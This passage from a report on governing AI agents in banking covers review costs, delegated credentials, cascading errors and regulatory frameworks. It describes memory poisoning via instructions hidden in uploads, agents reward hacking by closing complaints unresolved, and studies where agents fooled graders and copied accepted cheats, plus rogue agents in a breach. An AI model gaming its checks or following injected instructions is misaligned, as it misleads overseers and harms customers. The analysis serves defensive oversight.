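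These were stated preferences about hiring, and bank customers with a $35 fee may care less. Wang and colleagues also point out that a nominal human in the loop gives applicants no recourse they can use. Similarly, an employee who silently approves answers does little for a customer who gets a wrong one.

Reviewing appeals is a better use of the same employee's time. Suppose 40 customers a day ask for a person to look again, and the assistant was wrong in 12 of those cases. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take ten hours, but 30% of the cases she reads contain an error, and the customers have told her what they think went wrong. However, a widow who believes that the bank never waives fees won't appeal, so reviewers also need to sample the answers that discourage people from applying.

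Requiring human approval before an action is harder to justify. If a review takes two minutes at $40 an hour, it costs $1.33. When 1% of answers are wrong and the reviewer finds 70% of them, the bank pays about $190 for each error caught. In the riskiest tenth of answers, where 6% are wrong, it pays about $32. Spending $32 is clearly worthwhile to catch a wrongly denied right that would cost $500, but it is a waste of money to catch an error in a branch's opening hours.

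If 2% of refund requests are wrong, catching one costs about $95, so the $50 approval limit in the control table would lose money on the smallest refunds reviewed. The bank might accept that loss if it wants a named person responsible for each payment, or if the law requires human involvement. It should then give the reviewer the time and power to refuse. If it can't, it should raise the limit and move the reviewer to appeals.

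## Which risks of AI agents remain uncovered

An employee who approves refunds one at a time can at least see each request. Suppose the bank now lets the fee assistant pay refunds of up to $50 by itself and call three other agents. One searches customer records, another sends payments, and the third, which comes from a vendor, logs and closes complaints. When a customer asks about her $35 fee, the four agents exchange about twenty messages and tool calls before she gets a reply, and no employee reads any of them.

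Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed".

### Which earlier controls still hold

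The table shows what happens to the fee assistant's existing controls when it starts to work with other agents.

| Control | What it still does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of refundable fees in the payment software | Stops refunds of invented fees and payments to new accounts | The payments agent has a second tool that skips the list |
| Daily limit on refunds | Caps the total loss | Each agent has its own counter, so four limits of $5,000 allow $20,000 |
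| Session tied to the logged-in customer | Keeps her out of other people's accounts | The next agent receives a request from the fee assistant, not from her |
| Injection filter | Screens customers' messages and uploads | Nobody applies it to text from other agents |
| Grounding check | Catches unsupported statements in replies | It doesn't cover actions or messages between agents |
| Human approval | Can stop a large or unusual refund | The reviewer sees the last step, but the error came earlier |
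| Validation before launch | Finds faults in each agent | Agents may behave differently once they work together |

The limits in the payment software hold up best because they apply equally to every agent. The bank only has to make sure no agent can reach the money another way. Controls that screen text hold up less well because each extra agent adds unscreened text. Text passed between agents was also the weak point when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL.

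### Borrowed credentials and unclear delegation

The payments agent serves the whole bank, so it needs permission to send money for any customer. When the fee assistant requests a refund, the payments agent sends it under its own credentials. The fee assistant is only authorized to reverse listed fees, but it can in effect send any payment that the payments agent can.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists ten main risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises one of them as agents reusing, escalating or leaking access they inherited. TechRepublic adds that many agents run under an employee's login or a shared system account, so a bank may be unable to work out afterwards which agent acted and for whom.

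The bank can prevent the borrowing by passing everyone's limits along with the request. Let C be all payments that involve the customer's own account, A all reversals of listed fees, and P all payments up to $500, which is the payments agent's limit. With borrowed credentials, the software accepts anything in P. It should accept only what is in

C ∩ A ∩ P,

which leaves reversals of listed fees on the customer's own account.

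The payment software needs proof of C and A that no language model can write, such as a digitally signed record from the bank's login system. If the only proof is the assistant's statement that it is acting for Maria Lopez, an attacker who misleads the assistant can make it name anyone.

A customer's request can also be too vague to show what she has authorised. If she writes "please sort this out", she has probably asked for a refund, but she hasn't clearly agreed to let the bank close her complaint. The bank has to decide in advance which actions such a request covers.

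JPMorganChase told the FSB that it is adapting its governance to agents. The practices it lists include tracing each action to an agent, defining the authority people have delegated to it, checking actions as they happen, and using "circuit breakers" that stop an agent automatically.

### Errors over many steps

If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds

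0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of the time. With 10,000 refund requests a month, about 1,800 would go wrong somewhere. For 99% of whole tasks to succeed, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

Errors at different steps are rarely independent. The share of tasks that fail could be anywhere from 1%, if the same difficult requests cause the errors at every step, to 20%, if every error falls on a different request. The bank therefore can't calculate the failure rate from tests of the separate agents and has to test whole tasks.

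Checks between steps help a lot. If software catches 90% of the errors at each step and a second attempt always works, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and about 98% of tasks succeed. Such checks are easy to write for an account number, which either exists or doesn't, but much harder to write for a summary of a complaint.

The errors that get through can be difficult to trace. If the records agent wrongly reports that an account is in joint names, the other three agents may do their jobs perfectly and still refuse a widow her waiver. American Banker describes this as one agent's output becoming the next one's input, and cites a finding by Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. Galileo sells software for monitoring AI, and the figure must depend on how the agents were connected, so a bank shouldn't expect the same percentage.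 It can measure its own rate by planting a wrong fact in a test system and counting how many later decisions change.

### Corrupted memory and tools

Agents often keep notes between conversations so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. A hidden instruction in an uploaded letter might make the fee assistant save a note that this customer always qualifies for refunds. A month later, the software loads the note as if it were the bank's own record. An injection filter that checks only new uploads will miss the note, and deleting the letter won't remove it.

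The bank can store each note with its source and trust a note based on a letter no more than the letter itself. It should also give notes an expiry date and decide refunds from the fee record instead of the notes.

Tools can change in a similar way. An agent chooses a tool by reading its description, and a vendor may alter the description or the tool after the bank has reviewed both. OWASP (2025) gives the example of an exploit involving GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The bank can approve fixed versions of its own tools and retest them after each change. It can't do this with the vendor's complaints agent, which runs on the vendor's servers, so it should treat that agent's replies as untrusted text.

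### Harmful conduct without an attacker

Agents can also do harm when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose the bank scores the complaints agent on how many complaints it resolves within a day, and the software counts a complaint as resolved once the agent closes it. The agent may start closing complaints without fixing anything. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a good score is called reward hacking.

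Limits on access do little to prevent a bank's AI agent from closing complaints it should leave open, because the agent has to be able to close complaints. Injection filters find nothing because there is no attack. The bank's figures improve, so managers may take a while to notice.

Agents have already harmed an outside business. Rogue agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites the case as an example of how dangerous strong reward-seeking can be, even if it appears only in certain situations. The foundation also infers that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, other copies are likely to follow.

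A bank that runs all four of its agents on the same model risks having them misbehave together. If each agent misbehaved 1% of the time, independently of the others, all four would do so at once only one time in 100 million. If the same situation triggers all of them, they could all misbehave at once nearly 1% of the time. A fifth copy of the model would then be a poor supervisor. The foundation recommends that monitors always use a different model, ideally from a different family.

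### How misconduct spreads between agents

Google DeepMind watched misconduct spread through a group of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) reports that the agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them discovered how to fool the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the system added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

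Checking a sample of the results every week would have been far too slow. But the pace was a warning sign, because it nearly doubled, from 0.65 to 1.26 problems a minute, even though the remaining problems were presumably harder. A bank could set an alarm that automatically pauses the agents when refunds or closed complaints jump suddenly.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code to make the faulty test pass. In most experiments,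 agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with each entry labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause seems to have been one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

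Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too. The table shows how three OpenAI models responded to different numbers of accepted cheats.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. These agents could see from the label that the cheat had failed review, but they could also see from the code how to pass the test. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

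Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheating agents after three rounds was 12%.

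Warnings worked much better when the system hadn't yet accepted the cheat. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

These rates probably overstate the risk for a bank. Agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating, whereas a complaints agent can usually succeed by resolving the complaint. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the networks.

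The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result alone isn't enough reason for a bank to choose a provider.

The bank's complaints log works much like Vaid's shared record. If the log marks a wrongly closed complaint as "resolved", any agent that reads it can learn how to get the same result. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The bank could count a complaint as resolved only when the customer confirms it or when it passes a check that the agents can't read. Removing rejected work from the log also seems sensible, but Vaid didn't test this.

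Starting each case in a new conversation should also reduce cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

### Customers' own agents

Customers may use agents too. Maria Lopez could give a personal AI assistant her bank password and tell it to recover every fee she has paid this year. The bank would see an ordinary login with the right password. Tying the session to the customer doesn't help, because the bank's software treats the agent as the customer.

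Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore, advised consumers in November not to share their login details with agents because the safeguards are insufficient. Chia said a financial institution can't tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is staying within the customer's instructions (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). Many institutions have no terms or channels for agents.

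It is also unclear who should pay if the agent makes a mistake. In the US, Regulation E limits customers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. But it generally treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave someone her login details and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is not settled whether this exception applies when she gave the details to software rather than a person.

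Customers' agents could also weaken the bank's other controls. An agent doesn't tire, so it might rephrase a refund request 200 times until the fee assistant approves it. This could work because a language model, unlike a fixed refund rule, might not give the same answer every time.

### Liability and insurance

Suppose the vendor's complaints agent wrongly flags 3,000 customers to the bank's payments agent as eligible for a $50 refund, and the bank loses $150,000. The vendor can argue that the bank's payments agent should have checked, and the model provider can argue that both companies used its model badly. American Banker reports that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the bank pays this vendor $40,000 a year, the bank will lose at least $110,000 even if the vendor admits fault.

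Insurance may not cover the remaining risks. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which writes policy forms for US insurers, has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion is optional, so the bank has to check whether its own policy includes it.

General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, so the bank would more likely claim under its professional liability, cyber or crime policy. But a policy against theft or hacking may not pay when an agent causes the damage without any attacker, and a policy for professional mistakes may not have been written with software decisions in mind. The bank should ask its insurer about a few specific cases and get the answers in writing.

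American Banker also argues that a bank should be able to name a person, rather than a committee, who is accountable for each agent. A bank with four agents would need to name a fifth person who is accountable for how the agents work together.

### OWASP's list and Singapore's checkpoint

OWASP's December 2025 list for agentic applications includes ten risks: hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, people's excessive trust in agents, and rogue agents. It covers most of the fee assistant's new gaps, but not customers' own agents or insurance.

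OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. This goes further than least privilege. For example, the complaints agent may need access to complaints, but it could propose closing them instead of closing them itself. The principle is sound, but the bank still has to work out how much autonomy each task needs.

Singapore's SAFR framework (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. MAS published the framework with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026. Fintech News Singapore describes four components: the agent's identity, a store of the institution's rules, a "disposition engine" that determines what happens to each proposed action, and an audit log in which any tampering can be detected.

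The disposition engine can reach four decisions, which the bank might apply to refunds as follows:

- approve a refund of one listed fee to the account that paid it
- reject a payment to an account that the customer has never used
- send a request for several refunds after a death to an employee
- allow a customer's third refund in a year, but flag it for monitoring

The bank can build SAFR into the agent, so that the agent produces a record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems safer for refunds because it doesn't rely on a possibly misled agent to describe its own action correctly. But it may receive only the request, not the reasons for it.

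The quality of the rules also limits what SAFR can do. If they allow the complaints agent to close any complaint, the checkpoint will approve and log every wrongful closure. It will also approve a harmful series of individually permitted actions, unless the rules also cover totals and sequences.

Firms have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and client work, and the white paper includes cases from Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and others. These cases suggest the framework is workable, but measuring how many losses it prevents would require comparing agents that use it with similar agents that don't. SAFR is also voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate either.

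### Know Your Agent and NIST's work on identity

MAS plans to develop a Know Your Agent protocol in SAFR's next phase. A customer's agent would give the bank information about its identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, its origin and its reliability. The bank could then decide what the agent may do and give it a separate secure channel. For example, Maria Lopez's agent might be able to request refunds on her account but not transfer her savings, and she wouldn't need to share her password.

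An agent with a valid identity and mandate can still make mistakes or follow an instruction hidden in a web page. The protocol would therefore help most if the bank's software enforced the mandate as a limit. Someone also has to judge an agent's reliability, and a rating from the company that sells the agent would be weak evidence.

MAS will test related ideas with the Future of Finance Institute in a sandbox, a controlled trial with real firms. In one trial, a company's agents could move money between accounts within limits that the company and its bank set. In *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026), Chia says that "we are at an early stage of agentic use", but that adoption could grow rapidly.

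In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre in the US published a concept paper on agent identity, proposing a project to show how organisations could apply to AI agents the existing standards for identifying users and granting them access. The project would mainly help with borrowed credentials inside the bank, while Know Your Agent is for agents that come from outside.

### How far the frameworks cover the gaps

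In the table, "general" means that a provision applies to all AI and so reaches the gap without mentioning it specifically. The table omits broad duties such as consumer protection law because they apply to every row. SR 26-2 excludes agentic AI, so it would have "nothing" in every row.

| Gap | Specific US law | OCC framework | MAS guidelines | OWASP list | SAFR | Agent identity work (MAS, NIST) |
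|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credentials and unclear delegation | Binding rule (access to customer data) | Guidance | Guidance (general) | Guidance | Proposal | Proposal |
| Errors over many steps | Nothing | Guidance (general) | Guidance (general) | Guidance | Proposal (each action separately) | Nothing |
| Corrupted memory and tools | Nothing | Guidance (tools) | Guidance (general) | Guidance | Proposal (resulting actions only) | Nothing |
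| Harmful conduct without an attacker | Nothing | Guidance (general) | Guidance (general) | Guidance | Proposal | Nothing |
| Spread between agents | Nothing | Guidance (general) | Guidance (general) | Guidance | Nothing | Nothing |
| Customers' own agents | Binding rule (unclear for agents) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Proposal | Proposal |
| Liability and insurance | Nothing | Guidance (vendors) | Guidance (third-party AI) | Nothing | Proposal (records only) | Nothing |

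The two binding rules are older than AI agents. Federal security standards require banks to control access to customer data, and Regulation E covers unauthorised transfers. The MAS guidelines don't apply until October 2027. A bank that deploys the four agents this month will therefore find plenty of advice about credentials and tools, but very little about misconduct that spreads between agents or about who pays for it.

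### The dispute over binding rules

US banking agencies have so far avoided writing binding rules for agents. Events since they issued SR 26-2 in April partly support this caution, because much of the evidence on how misconduct spreads between agents is only a few months old. A rule written in early 2026 might have required an employee to approve every action, which would have been expensive and not very safe, because reviewers miss many errors.

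In October, Anand and colleagues reported that three top US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank may therefore have to show an examiner that it controls its agents before any agency has defined adequate control.

Pape reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Senator Mark Warner has asked the Treasury about its plans for rules on agents. He argues that agents, especially in finance, should owe a "duty of loyalty" to the people they act for, according to Capitol Releases. Such a duty could help stop Maria Lopez's own agent from steering her towards a lender that pays the agent's developer. It fits the bank's fee assistant less well, because that assistant acts for the bank.

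Parts of the industry also support legislation. The American Fintech Council (2026), which represents fintech companies and banks, endorsed Warner's AI AGENT Act in August and called for a unified federal approach. Its members would benefit from avoiding different rules in every state, so the endorsement doesn't show that they want strict rules.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that revising the existing guidance won't be enough, because one-time validation and periodic reviews can't keep up with systems that adapt and interact. It proposes four layers instead: controls beside each model, controls across the firm, agents that regulators run to look for dangerous patterns across the industry, and independent audits. The third layer could detect problems that no single bank can see, such as trading agents at several firms learning to manipulate a market. But regulators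 would need live data from every firm, and their own agents could have the same faults as the agents they monitor.

Singapore is taking a middle course. MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). By then it should have results from the SAFR pilots and the sandbox. The disadvantage is that banks won't wait for that guidance before deploying agents. American Banker cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way to govern them.

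The case for binding rules is strongest where customers bear the loss. A bank has a strong incentive to stop agents from sending its money to thieves, so guidance may be enough for refund limits and credentials. It has less incentive to scrutinize an agent that closes complaints quickly, because quick closures cut the bank's costs and improve its figures. A short rule could require banks to log what agents do, let customers reach a person, and compensate them when an agent causes a loss. Those requirements would still make sense if the technology changed, and regulators could put the technical tests in guidance that they can revise every year.
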